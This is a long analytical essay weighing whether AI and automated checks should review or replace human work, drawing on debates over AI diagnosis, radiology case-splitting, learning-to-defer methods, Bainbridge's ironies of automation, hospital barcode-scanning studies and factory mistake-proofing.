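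The argument is weaker where skilled workers are available but expensive. Landi (2026), in *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash*, reports an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that AI can already perform 16% to 22% of outpatient care in the United States. Giving AI that work could free doctors to see patients who now wait months. It could also let an insurer offer poorer patients a machine instead of the doctor they would otherwise have seen. The machine may be better than no care but worse than that doctor, so the case for using it would have to rest on its accuracy or its price.

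### What the critics dispute

According to The Medical Republic, John Whyte of the AMA has said that Emanuel may be right about the tasks, but that "medicine is not a collection of tasks". He told Axios that performing a diagnostic test is not in itself the practice of medicine, which he called an art. Even if he is right, a hospital could let AI diagnose if it is better at it, and still employ people for everything else. To defend the doctor's place in diagnosis, Whyte would need to show that handing it to AI makes the rest of the care worse.

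In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Wachter (2026) agrees that AI will often outperform doctors when it receives a curated set of facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. But he compares the doctor to a hotel doorman, whose other duties the hotel may discover only after it installs an automatic door. In UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, physicians at Virginia and Harvard, accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but argue that a person must weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk of a treatment and answer for the outcome.

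Vinay Prasad, an oncologist, is less troubled. He thinks it entirely possible that AI alone will make some medical decisions better than doctors do, even doctors who use AI. Patients will still need comfort, he says, but he guesses that long conversations about the end of life take up about 5% of an oncologist's week, and a nurse could have many of them. He also thinks it odd to single out the authors' conflicts of interest, because most people who write essays for JAMA profit from what they recommend. His main complaint is that both sides are arguing about the future, which won't help a doctor decide what to do in clinic tomorrow.

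The essay's more serious problem is its evidence. The cardiologist Eric Topol said its claim "remains unproven" because the studies did not test AI in real-world medicine. Emanuel told Southwick that only a few of the studies took place in real clinical situations, and he attributed this to a lack of rules covering regulation, liability and payment. Sumant Ranji adds in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that many of the studies measure steps such as ordering the right test or following a guideline. He says hospitals have learned from decades of quality improvement that better scores on such steps don't always make patients healthier.

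Experiments with written cases may also underestimate what a human reviewer adds. A reader replying to Prasad's article argued that someone has already gathered and checked the facts in a written case, so the doctor has nothing to correct. In a clinic, the record may contain an old misdiagnosis that a doctor might discover by talking to the patient.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer some of these criticisms in a reply that Wachter published. Wachter had cited an Oxford study in which laypeople using AI reached much worse diagnoses than AI did from written cases. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the laypeople were describing someone else's illness and lost details, for example by describing the worst headache of a patient's life as a "bad headache". This is a fair criticism, though real patients also play down their symptoms.

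Emanuel and Baker-Butler put more weight on a study of 461 real patient visits, in which AI questioned patients through an online chat and then recommended treatment. Reviewers rated 77.1% of the AI's recommendations optimal, compared with 67.1% of the doctors'. Emanuel and Baker-Butler stress that the doctors had access to the AI's recommendations, but the doctors may not have read them. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* notes that the study covered simple complaints in virtual urgent care, and that the reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI. The AI also made no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low, so a clinic that used it would still need doctors for those patients.

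Whyte has also complained that some of the studies the essay cites contradict its conclusions, according to a *Wired* report relayed by the Chinese technology site IT Home. In the same report, Emanuel says the essay's forecast that AI will pull further ahead of doctors is about medicine four years from now, and asks whether AI won't be far more advanced than doctors by then. AI has improved quickly enough to make that forecast reasonable, but it is a reason to run trials in clinics first and change the rules for each task when the results come in.

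### Does the argument apply to machines that check people?

The essay is mainly about people who review a machine's work. In an automated check, the machine reviews the person's work, so nobody can turn the machine's correct answer into a wrong one. The nearest equivalent is a nurse ignoring a correct alert, which leaves an error in place but doesn't create one.

Replacement can still be the better choice because a check may not catch enough human errors to match the machine. If nurses err on 5% of doses and a machine working alone would err on 0.1%, a check on the nurses would have to intercept 98% of their errors to do as well. A ward that scans only 80% of doses cannot reach that rate, however good the software is. As machines improve, the required interception rate approaches 100%, so each skipped scan or ignored alert matters more.

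Emanuel and Baker-Butler make a version of this argument about driving. They liken keeping doctors in the loop to letting people drive cars with automatic safety features, which they say still kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would. With automatic braking, a machine checks a human driver, so the comparison fits automated checks better than it fits the doctors they were writing about. It also relies on a single figure from another field, where a machine can already do the whole job.

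Many machines that check human work cannot do that work themselves. A barcode scanner can detect that a nurse has picked up the wrong drug, but it cannot replace the nurse because it cannot examine a patient or give an injection. The essay's argument for replacement is stronger for checks that use a language model, because a model that can recognise a wrong diagnosis can often suggest the right one. But the model in the Nairobi clinics works from notes that a clinician wrote after questioning and examining the patient. To replace the clinician, it would have to gather that information itself, and a trial that gave it the clinician's notes would not test whether it could.

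## Two views that reject the choice between checking and replacing

The arguments for checking people's work and for replacing people both assume that either a person or a machine must do the whole job. Some radiology researchers would instead divide the work case by case, with the machine reading the X-rays it can handle reliably and people reading the rest. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, object to the choice itself. They argue that giving a machine part of a job changes the parts people keep.

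### Dividing the cases

Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued for separate roles for radiologists and AI in a July 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*. Several studies found that radiologists did not perform better with AI assistance, contrary to many people's expectations. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* quotes Rajpurkar's explanation: "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves." They follow some wrong suggestions because of automation bias, but they also give correct ones too little weight, which he calls automation neglect.

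One remedy is to divide the stages of each case between the AI and the radiologist. The AI could assemble the patient's history before the radiologist reads the scan, or draft the report afterwards. Carey's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* reports that Rajpurkar and Topol prefer to divide the caseload instead. For example, an AI might clear normal scans by itself and pass abnormal ones to a radiologist. Rajpurkar and Topol oppose complete automation and want hospitals to pilot any division of work before relying on it.

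Rajpurkar also worked on an experiment that supports the idea. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. They raised accuracy when the AI was confident and lowered it when the AI was uncertain. The clinical history did improve accuracy, so the radiologists could use information that the AI lacked.

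The radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight they should have, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, though both came from the same image. If a shadow makes the radiologist suspect pneumonia and also raises the AI's estimate of pneumonia, the radiologist counts the shadow twice.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated the best way to assign each case, counting $10 for a radiologist's time and trying a range of costs for a missed finding. When a miss cost less than $100, the best assignment gave almost every case to the AI alone. When misses were very costly, radiologists took part in about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists learned to combine the AI's prediction with their own reading correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI. The AI dates from 2019, and a newer one would probably take a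 larger share of cases.

### How a model learns to defer

Computer scientists have worked on the same problem under the name "learning to defer". In an older method, a model gives no answer when the probability it assigns to its best answer falls below a fixed threshold. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) proposed training the model to reduce the errors of the whole system, including those a person makes on the cases the model leaves unanswered.

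Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, do this with two components: a classifier that predicts the answer and a "rejector" that decides whether the classifier or the expert should give it. The training data must therefore include the expert's answers as well as the correct ones. The ideal rule is:

defer if P(expert is right on this case) ≥ P(machine's best answer is right on this case)

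Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to a diagnosis. A fixed threshold of 90% would send the case to a doctor, but if doctors are right on only 60% of such cases, sending it there makes an error more likely. The ideal rule leaves the case with the model. It would also send a case to a doctor when the model assigns a 95% probability to its diagnosis, if the doctor would be right 98% of the time.

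To apply the rule, the system needs a good estimate of the person's accuracy, which can change within a morning. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy scans they correctly cleared fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The paper's system tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and defers to the expert less when that accuracy falls. It outperformed standard methods on three tasks, but the experts were simulated. The system also needs the correct answers to compare against, and in a hospital these may arrive weeks later or never.

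Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, object that deferral gives each case to either the person or the model, so the person can contribute only a final answer. They propose a system that decides when to request human input and feeds it into a second model. That would suit the radiologists in the Agarwal experiment, who had valuable extra information but combined it badly with the AI's.

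### What the gain depends on

Suppose people get 25 of 1,000 cases wrong, or 2.5%. A machine is confident on 600 of the cases and gets 0.5% of those wrong. People get 4% of the other 400 wrong.

| Who handles the cases | Errors on the 600 | Errors on the 400 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People handle all | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Machine handles the 600, people the 400 | 3 | 16 | 19 |
| Machine handles all, with 6% error on the 400 | 3 | 24 | 27 |

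Dividing the cases produces fewer errors than either alternative, even though the machine is worse than people overall, and it leaves people with 600 fewer cases to handle. A check on people handling all 1,000 cases would have to catch 24% of their errors to do as well. A hospital could also divide the cases and check people's work. If a check catches half of people's errors, using it on all 1,000 cases leaves 12.5 errors, while dividing the cases and checking only the 400 that people handle leaves 11.

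The gain disappears if the machine's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. If it errs on 2% of its 600 cases instead of 0.5%, total errors rise to 28, and no person sees the 12 cases it got wrong. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI model shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a 52-year-old woman whose scan led to a diagnosis of early breast cancer. The AI's prediction for that scan counted as certain, and the AI would not have recalled her.

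That case comes from research on a system that accepts the AI's confident decisions and sends the other scans to two radiologists. Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* reports that the researchers tried several measures of uncertainty. With the best one, the system found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, nearly the same rate as when two radiologists read every scan. A hospital therefore has to test the uncertainty measure as carefully as the predictions.

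Caution also reduces the number of cases a machine can handle. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* found that, at a clinically acceptable threshold, AI could identify half of the normal chest X-rays. Because most of the X-rays were abnormal, excluding those would cut the reporting workload by only 15%. If the machine in the example handled 150 cases instead of 600, with the same error rates, it would prevent 1.5 errors instead of six.

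### When people see only the hard cases

The example also assumes that people still err on 4% of the hard cases when those are the only cases they see. If that rate rises above 5.5%, the division produces more errors than having people handle every case.

Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, give several reasons why radiologists' error rate might rise. A list of complex scans is more tiring. Radiologists who rarely see a normal scan may lose confidence in calling one normal, and trainees may never gain that confidence. Nash and colleagues suggest more breaks and randomly allocating normal scans to radiologists. Having radiologists re-read a random sample of the scans the AI cleared would also reveal some of its mistakes, which routine comparisons between radiologists would no longer catch. For now the question is hypothetical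 in the United Kingdom, where the law requires a human to sign off each report.

Telling people that a machine has deferred to them can itself affect their judgement. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. An AI estimated the likelihood of three possible causes. For some clinicians, the researchers hid the AI's wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones, and showed a message saying that the model "defers to you".

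On these decisions, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI, 50% when they saw the wrong predictions, and 55% when the AI deferred. Deferral was better than bad advice, but clinicians withheld needed treatment in 42% of decisions after a deferral, compared with 31% without AI. They had confirmed beforehand that a deferral was not a prediction either way, yet some may have read it as a sign that the disease was absent.

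The overall fall from 62% to 55% could be due to chance. If people's errors on the 400 hard cases rose in the same proportion, the division would prevent about three errors instead of six. The experiment differs from a divided caseload, though, because the AI still displayed its other predictions for the same patient. Better wording of the deferral message might also help. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) found, in a wildlife conservation task, that people's accuracy on deferred cases depended on what the system told them about the deferral.

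### The substitution myth

Human-factors researchers have argued about how to divide work between people and machines since at least 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues compared what each does best. Such comparisons became known as MABA-MABA lists, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Learning to defer refines the idea by comparing people and machines on each case instead of each type of task.

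Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that no refinement can fix the approach of deciding "who does what", because it assumes that a machine can take over one task and leave the rest of the job unchanged. In practice, they say, automation transforms the work and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. Woods and Erik Hollnagel, among others, call this assumption about machines taking over single tasks the substitution myth.

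Supervision is the simplest example of what the choice between checking and replacing leaves out. According to a systems-engineering abstract listed by MetaTOC, moving work to a machine creates the new work of making sure the machine functions properly. A nurse whose patient is on an automatic insulin pump no longer works out doses, but must respond to the pump's alarms and confirm its glucose readings.

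The worked example depends on the same assumption, because it uses the 4% error rate of people who handle all 1,000 cases for people who handle only the hardest 400.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that automating the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts that remain harder. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about industrial process plants and aircraft cockpits. She argues that designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can, and leave the operators with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate.

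One such part is taking over when the automation fails. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. These skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching screens may perform like a beginner. Yet an operator usually takes over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

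The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over has no time for that. The automation may also have been compensating for a fault, which would hide the fault until it was beyond control.

Supervising the machine is no easier, and Bainbridge calls it an impossible task. A company installs a control system because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asks the operator to judge whether those decisions are right.

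She also warns that early automated systems relied on people who had learned the job by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. A hospital that tests dividing cases between AI and experienced radiologists could therefore get better results than the same division would produce 20 years later.

### A check changes the work too

On this view, an automated check also changes the job it is supposed to leave alone. A barcode scanner gives nurses new tasks, such as finding a readable wristband and dealing with false alarms, and some nurses work around it. Relying on the scanner can make nurses less careful.

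Bainbridge generally prefers checks on the effects of an action to checks on the steps, because an operator may have a sound reason to take different steps. This is good advice for a plant where operators can see and correct a mistake within seconds. It is less useful for an injection, which a nurse cannot undo.

Her argument still counts more heavily against replacement than against checks. She writes that automation gives operators a task that "is only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone who is actively running the process. That describes a nurse who gives each dose with a scanner's help, but not one who watches a pump.

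### What the critique leaves undecided

Dekker and Woods would replace the question of who does what with "How do we make them get along together?" A hospital manager could accept their whole argument and still not know what to buy, because the manager has to decide what the machine will do before anyone can make it work well with the staff.

Bainbridge offers more help because her rules divide the work according to the time available, which designers can often estimate. If a process is cheap and simple to shut down, it should shut down automatically when something fails. If people have several minutes to respond, they can take over. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot achieve that and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

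Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, uses the phrase "The higher the tree, the harder it falls" to describe a broader principle that the more a machine does, the more it helps when it is right and the more it hurts when it fails.

Suppose a ward with checked nurses makes 12 errors on a normal day and 25 when the software fails. With full automation, it makes 5 on a normal day and 100 when the software fails. Full automation produces fewer errors overall only if the software fails on less than about 8.5% of days. To use this comparison, the ward would need to know how its staff perform under each arrangement, both when the software works and when it fails. In 1951, Fitts and his colleagues called for research comparing human and machine performance. Jamieson and Skraaning recall this in an exchange about why models of automation still predict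 operators' behaviour poorly.

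## How many errors checks catch in hospitals and factories

Studies of barcode scanning on working hospital wards offer some of the best evidence of how much an automated check achieves. In three studies of general wards, drug errors other than mistimed doses fell by between a fifth and three fifths after hospitals introduced scanning. The size of the fall depended on how the hospital packaged its drugs, how often nurses scanned them, and which kinds of error the researchers counted.

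### What a barcode scan can detect

Helmons, Wargel and Daniels (2009), in *Effect of bar-code-assisted medication administration on medication administration errors and accuracy*, describe a typical system at a teaching hospital in San Diego. A doctor enters an order on a computer, and the order appears in the patient's electronic medication record. When a dose is due, the software adds it to a list, and the nurse takes the drug from a cabinet on the ward. At the bedside, the nurse scans the patient's wristband and each package, and the software checks the drug, its form, the dose and the time against the order.

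Checking a drug's bar code against the doctor's order can detect a drug meant for another patient, a tablet of the wrong strength, or a dose that the doctor has cancelled. But it can't detect a wrong drug in a correctly labelled package or a mistake in the order itself. Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Medication Errors Occurring with the Use of Bar-Code Administration Technology* (2008) collects reports from hospitals where errors got past the scanner for these and other reasons.

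In one case, a doctor ordered lamotrigine, an epilepsy drug, but the pharmacy entered lamivudine, an antiviral. Every later scan matched the drug to the wrong entry, so the error lasted until a doctor reviewed the patient's medication list. In another, the pharmacy put a hydrogen peroxide label on a bottle of magnesium citrate, a laxative. The patient was due to have the peroxide applied to her face, and scanning the label would not have caught the mistake.

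Other errors happen after the scan. A nurse correctly scanned a 1 mg tablet for a 0.5 mg dose but forgot to break it in half. Another scanned a syringe of sodium bicarbonate but then picked up and injected a syringe of morphine. Nurses can also miss the result of a scan. One nurse walked into the wrong room, scanned the patient there, and gave three drugs without looking at the screen, which showed that it was the wrong patient.

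Staff can only report the errors they notice, so these cases don't show how common each failure is. Researchers have to watch nurses at work to find that out.

### Two studies at a Boston hospital

Poon, Keohane and colleagues studied medication errors at a Boston teaching hospital that was introducing barcode scanning together with an electronic medication record (*Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration*, 2010). They observed 14,041 doses, comparing units before and after the change. Clinicians then judged which errors could have harmed the patient.

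| Outcome | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Errors other than timing | 11.5% of doses | 6.8% of doses |
| Potentially harmful errors other than timing | 3.1% of doses | 1.6% of doses |
| Errors in copying orders | 6.1% of orders | None |

Timing errors, meaning doses given at least an hour early or late, fell by 27.3%, but the rate of potentially harmful timing errors did not change significantly.

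Wang (2011) notes in *Use of Bar-Code Technology to Reduce Drug Administration Errors* that nurses on the units with barcodes still gave 20% of doses without scanning them. If nurses made as many initial mistakes as before, the system intercepted about 41% of them. Since nurses scanned 80% of doses, detection and heeding together must have been about 52%, assuming that errors were equally common among scanned and unscanned doses. Scanning every dose would then have raised the interception rate only to about 52%. The remaining errors would still have reached patients, because the scan could not detect them or because nurses carried on despite a warning.

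The estimate is rough, partly because the electronic record may have prevented some mistakes before anyone scanned anything. The nurses also knew someone was watching them, and the hospital already had electronic prescribing and barcodes in its pharmacy. Even with the checks, nurses on these wards erred on 6.8% of doses, so a machine replacing them would have had to err on fewer to do better.

In an earlier study in the same hospital's pharmacy, *Medication dispensing errors and potential adverse drug events*, Poon, Cina and colleagues (2006) inspected 115,164 doses before the pharmacy adopted barcodes and 253,984 afterwards. They separated the errors that barcodes should catch, such as the wrong drug, strength or formulation, from those they cannot catch, such as the wrong number of doses or a missing warning label.

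After the pharmacy introduced barcodes, the errors they were designed to catch fell from 37 to 6 per 10,000 doses, a reduction of 85%. Errors of all kinds fell from 88 to 57, a reduction of only 36%, because the rate of other errors stayed at 51 per 10,000 doses. A hospital manager should care more about the 36% reduction than the 85%, and more still about which of the remaining errors are dangerous.

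Poon, Cina and colleagues report that the pharmacy used barcodes in three ways, with different results. In one, technicians took less common drugs from the shelves by hand and scanned every dose. Errors that barcodes should catch fell by 96%, and those that could harm a patient fell by 97%. In another, used for common drugs, the pharmacy bought a storage machine that directed technicians to the right compartment. They scanned one dose per batch when they stocked the machine and one when they took drugs out, and the two kinds of error fell by 93% and 86%.

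Drugs that were too large for the machine or needed refrigeration stayed on ordinary shelves, and technicians scanned only one dose from each batch they collected. For these drugs, the errors that barcodes should catch fell by 60%, but the potentially harmful ones rose from 6.8 to 16 per 10,000 doses. All 13 potentially life-threatening errors that the researchers found after the change came from this process and involved powerful intravenous drugs, including heparin, which prevents blood clots.

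If a technician collects a batch of ten vials and two are a neighbouring product that someone put on the wrong shelf, scanning one of the other eight approves all ten. Poon, Cina and colleagues also suspect that staff relied too much on the technology, though their data cannot confirm it. Checking one dose in ten may be worse than checking none if people assume the check covers all ten.

### Results at other hospitals

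Helmons and colleagues observed nurses at the San Diego hospital one month before barcode scanning began and three months after. On two general wards, timing errors rose and other errors fell by 58%, so the total error rate did not change significantly. Much of the 58% drop came from fewer missed doses and fewer drugs that were unavailable when the patient needed them. The software's list of doses due may have helped more with these than the scanner did.

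In the hospital's two intensive care units, non-timing errors fell from 11.0% to 9.9%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The researchers observed fewer than 400 doses in these units in each period and had planned the study to detect a fall of about half, so they could have missed a smaller benefit. Intensive care units also give more drugs by infusion, and a barcode on the bag doesn't show whether the pump is running at the right rate.

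*Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning* (Jessurun, Hunfeld and colleagues, 2021) studied six wards at a hospital in Rotterdam. The hospital introduced scanning along with a pharmacy robot that packed each dose in its own barcoded bag. The share of doses with an error fell from 19.5% to 15.8%, and the share with a potentially harmful error fell from 3.0% to 0.3%.

| Study and setting | Errors before | Errors after | Relative change |
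|---|---|---|---|
| Poon and colleagues, Boston | 11.5% | 6.8% | −41% |
| Helmons and colleagues, general wards | 8.0% | About 3.4% | −58% |
| Helmons and colleagues, intensive care | 11.0% | 9.9% | −10%, not significant |
| Jessurun and colleagues, Rotterdam | 19.5% | 15.8% | −19% |

All four rows leave out timing errors, but Jessurun and colleagues counted some errors that no barcode could prevent, such as injecting a drug too fast. That error rose from 3.4% to 5.1% of doses after the change. The smaller overall reduction in their study therefore doesn't mean that the scanners worked less well than those in Boston.

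Nurses in Rotterdam scanned only 56% of drugs and 14% of wristbands. Scanned drugs had an error rate of 13.0%, compared with 19.5% for unscanned ones, and all five potentially harmful errors after scanning began involved unscanned drugs. Part of the gap in error rates is an artefact, because a nurse who forgets a dose usually doesn't scan it either, so 30 of the 33 missed doses counted as unscanned. Without the missed doses, the rates are about 13% for scanned drugs and 16% for unscanned ones. Nurses may also have skipped the scan more often for drugs that were awkward to give, where mistakes were more likely anyway.

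The robot could also have prevented errors by supplying the right tablet before any nurse scanned it. The study measures the two changes together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

Packaging also affects what a barcode scan can check. Mahmoud, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings*, explain that American hospitals mostly buy or pack drugs as single doses, while British wards keep many drugs in the manufacturer's original boxes. The scanner can count tablets that each have their own barcode, but when the only barcode is on a box of 28, the scan confirms the product and not how many tablets the nurse takes out.

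A 2025 review by Tan, Bingham and Tong found only four studies of scanning in hospitals without single-dose packaging. One gave moderate evidence that scanning reduces some kinds of error, two gave weak evidence that it does, and the fourth gave weak evidence that it makes timing errors more common. Tan, Bingham and Tong call for more research, particularly on dosage errors.

Broader reviews are more favourable but don't settle how large the benefit is. Four systematic reviews, as summarised by Mahmoud and colleagues, suggest that barcode scanning may reduce errors in the patient, drug, dose and route but have little effect on timing. Results varied widely between hospitals, and most came from the United States. At the high end, AHRQ PSNet's *Effect of barcode-assisted medication administration on emergency department medication errors* (2013) reports an 80% reduction in errors in one urban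 emergency department.

*Assessing the effectiveness of interventions implemented by nurses* (Eze, Marufu and colleagues) pooled 14 studies of measures that nurses use against drug errors, including training and new technology. The odds of an error were 30% lower with these measures than with usual care, and technology built into the nurses' workflow was the most effective. But results varied so much across studies that the average is a poor predictor of the effect at a particular hospital.

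### Did fewer patients come to harm?

Most of these studies count errors that could have hurt someone. Fewer measure injuries, which are rarer and harder to trace to a particular dose.

The strongest evidence that barcode scanning reduces harm comes from a neonatal intensive care unit in Iowa. Morriss, Abramowitz and colleagues (2009), in *Effectiveness of a Barcode Medication Administration System*, followed 958 newborns who received 92,398 doses over 50 weeks. Researchers audited each baby's record daily, and assessors who did not know whether the system was in use judged which injuries were preventable. After adjusting for factors such as birth weight and number of doses, the study found that scanning lowered the risk of the preventable injuries it targeted by 47%, though the plausible range is wide, from 9% to 71%.

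The same unit also saw more complications with intravenous lines, an increase that was not statistically significant but worried the researchers. In a follow-up survey, *Nurses Don't Hate Change*, Morriss, Abramowitz and colleagues (2009) suggest that the computer may have distracted nurses, since it produced alerts for 31% of scheduled doses. Of 45 nurses who answered the question, 31 said the system distracted them from other care at least occasionally. If distraction did cause the complications, a study that counted only drug errors would have overstated the system's benefit by missing this harm.

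The Mayo Clinic introduced bar-code scanning of medications across 50 hospital units and kept records for more than six years. *Implementation of Bar-Code Medication Administration to Reduce Patient Harm* (Thompson, Swanson and colleagues, 2018) reports that harmful errors fell by 55%, from 0.65 to 0.29 per 100,000 doses. But harmful errors were already declining before the scanners arrived, and after allowing for that trend, the researchers could not show that scanning had reduced them. Their best estimate was that the rate was 27% higher than if the earlier trend had continued, with a range from 25% lower to 87% higher.

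The results were better for errors that caused major harm, which fell from one every 40 days to one every 156 days. Scanning roughly halved these errors by the model's estimate, though the uncertainty ranged from an 85% reduction to almost no effect.

The Mayo study also relied on staff to report errors voluntarily. Before scanning began, they reported 37 relevant errors per 100,000 doses. Observers in Boston found about 11,500 per 100,000, roughly 300 times as many, although most were harmless. A small change in what staff chose to report could therefore look like a change in safety. Reports of incidents unrelated to drugs did not fall, so staff probably had not lost interest in reporting generally.

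Together, the hospital studies make it likely that scanning prevents some injuries, but they give much better evidence about the number of errors than the number of injuries.

### How factories check assembly work

Shigeo Shingo, the engineer who developed mistake-proofing, argued in *Zero Quality Control* (1986) that inspecting finished products is a poor way to improve them. An inspector at the end of the line can remove a faulty product, but by then the factory may have made hundreds more with the same fault.

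Shingo wanted checks to happen as close as possible to the cause of a fault. Under his system of successive checks, each worker examines the previous worker's output before adding to it. This gives the previous worker prompt feedback from someone who has no reason to overlook a fault. Self-checks are faster still, but workers may miss a fault in their own output for the same reason that they made it. Source inspection means finding the conditions that lead to a fault, such as a part sitting the wrong way round in a press, and correcting them before the press closes.

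Shingo paired these checks with simple devices that examine every item. A contact device uses a product's shape or size. For example, a pin in a fixture stops a bracket from going in backwards. A counting device tracks a fixed number of parts or movements, and a clamp might hold a product until the worker has tightened all six screws. A sequence device confirms that steps happen in order, for example by keeping the next parts bin closed until the worker has taken something from the current one.

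Shingo's best-known example is a small switch with two buttons and a spring under each. Workers at Yamada Electric sometimes left out a spring, and customers received switches that didn't work. Managers had responded by telling the workers to be more careful. In 1961 Shingo suggested that workers first take two springs from the box and put them in a dish, then assemble the switch with those springs. If a spring was left in the dish, the worker could see at once that the switch was incomplete.

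With the dish, a worker only has to see whether a spring is left over, which is easier than telling whether a finished switch has two springs hidden inside it. The worker can still miss the leftover spring, so the mistake remains possible. The dish costs almost nothing, produces hardly any false alarms, and works on every switch.

Shingo reported that the change solved the problem, but he was the consultant who proposed it. Much of the published evidence for mistake-proofing has the same weakness, because it consists of case reports in which a company or its adviser describes a device that worked. Companies have little reason to publish their failures. They also tend to install a device after an unusually bad run of defects, when the rate would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. These reports are good evidence that a well-chosen device can nearly eliminate a particular mistake, but they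 can't show how much a typical device reduces errors.

### How many faults inspectors miss

There is better evidence about the human inspectors these devices are meant to relieve. *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (2015), by Judi See of Sandia National Laboratories, reports an experiment in which 82 inspectors from the American nuclear weapons programme examined 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, slightly more than the 80% See gives as the industry average. They also rejected 35% of the good parts.

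The inspectors were experienced, and a fault in the components they checked could be very serious, which may explain why they rejected so many good ones. Having others re-examine parts an inspector was unsure about was not an effective way to improve accuracy. One likely reason is that a scratch too faint for the first inspector to see is often too faint for the second.

Inspectors may do worse when faults are rare, as they are in a well-run factory. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers in a laboratory to search cluttered images for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They were not professional inspectors, but the result suggests that a test with many planted defects can overstate how well people will perform on a production line.

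Electronics manufacturers commonly use automated optical inspection, in which a camera photographs each circuit board and software compares the image with how a good board should look. The machine doesn't get tired, but real faults are rare, so false alarms can outnumber them, as they can with drug doses. If a board has 1,000 solder joints and the machine wrongly flags one good joint in 1,000, the average board produces one false alarm. If one board in 20 has a real fault, an operator who sorts the alarms sees about 20 false ones for each real one.

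The operator can still let a fault through by passing a joint that the machine correctly flagged. If the machine detects 98% of faults and the operator confirms 85% of those, the factory catches 83% of all faults.

Cameras with image-recognition software can check manual assembly for a missing part or a skipped step. They are more flexible than a fixture because an engineer can retrain the software for a new product instead of building new tooling. But the software can miss errors and flag correct work, so someone has to decide whether each alarm is real. A physical check, such as a dish that holds the springs for one unit, doesn't require this judgment because a leftover spring shows that one wasn't installed.

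### Why ruling out an error works better than a warning

The Boston hospital's results allow a direct comparison of the two approaches. Scanners warned nurses about mismatched drugs, and non-timing errors fell by 41%. The hospital also stopped having staff copy orders onto paper by hand, which cut transcription errors from 6.1% to zero without relying on anyone to notice a warning or agree with it.

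A warning fails to stop some errors because it isn't applied to them, some because it doesn't detect them, and some because people ignore it. A connector that won't fit the wrong line prevents nearly every instance of that one mistake, because it works each time someone tries to attach it and there is no warning to ignore.

A design that prevents one mistake can still allow others. A connector can prevent a nurse from attaching a feeding syringe to an intravenous line, but it can't prevent the syringe from containing the wrong feed. Removing a step can also remove a chance to catch an earlier error. Someone copying an order by hand might have questioned an odd dose, while an electronic record sends the order straight to the bedside.

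Designs of this kind also require the designer to know the right answer in advance. The answer must be the same every time, as with a switch that always needs two springs, and a device must be able to detect errors by testing something such as a shape, a number or an order of steps. Much skilled work doesn't meet these conditions. A nurse deciding whether to give a drowsy patient more morphine must weigh the pain against the danger to the patient's breathing, and the right decision for someone recovering from surgery may be wrong for someone who is dying.

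Software could block morphine whenever a patient's breathing falls below a fixed rate. That would prevent some overdoses, but it would also deny relief to a dying patient whose doctor had accepted the risk. The hospital could let staff override the block, but the block would then be only a warning, and its value would depend on whether the nurse paid attention to it.

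## Whether people act on alerts

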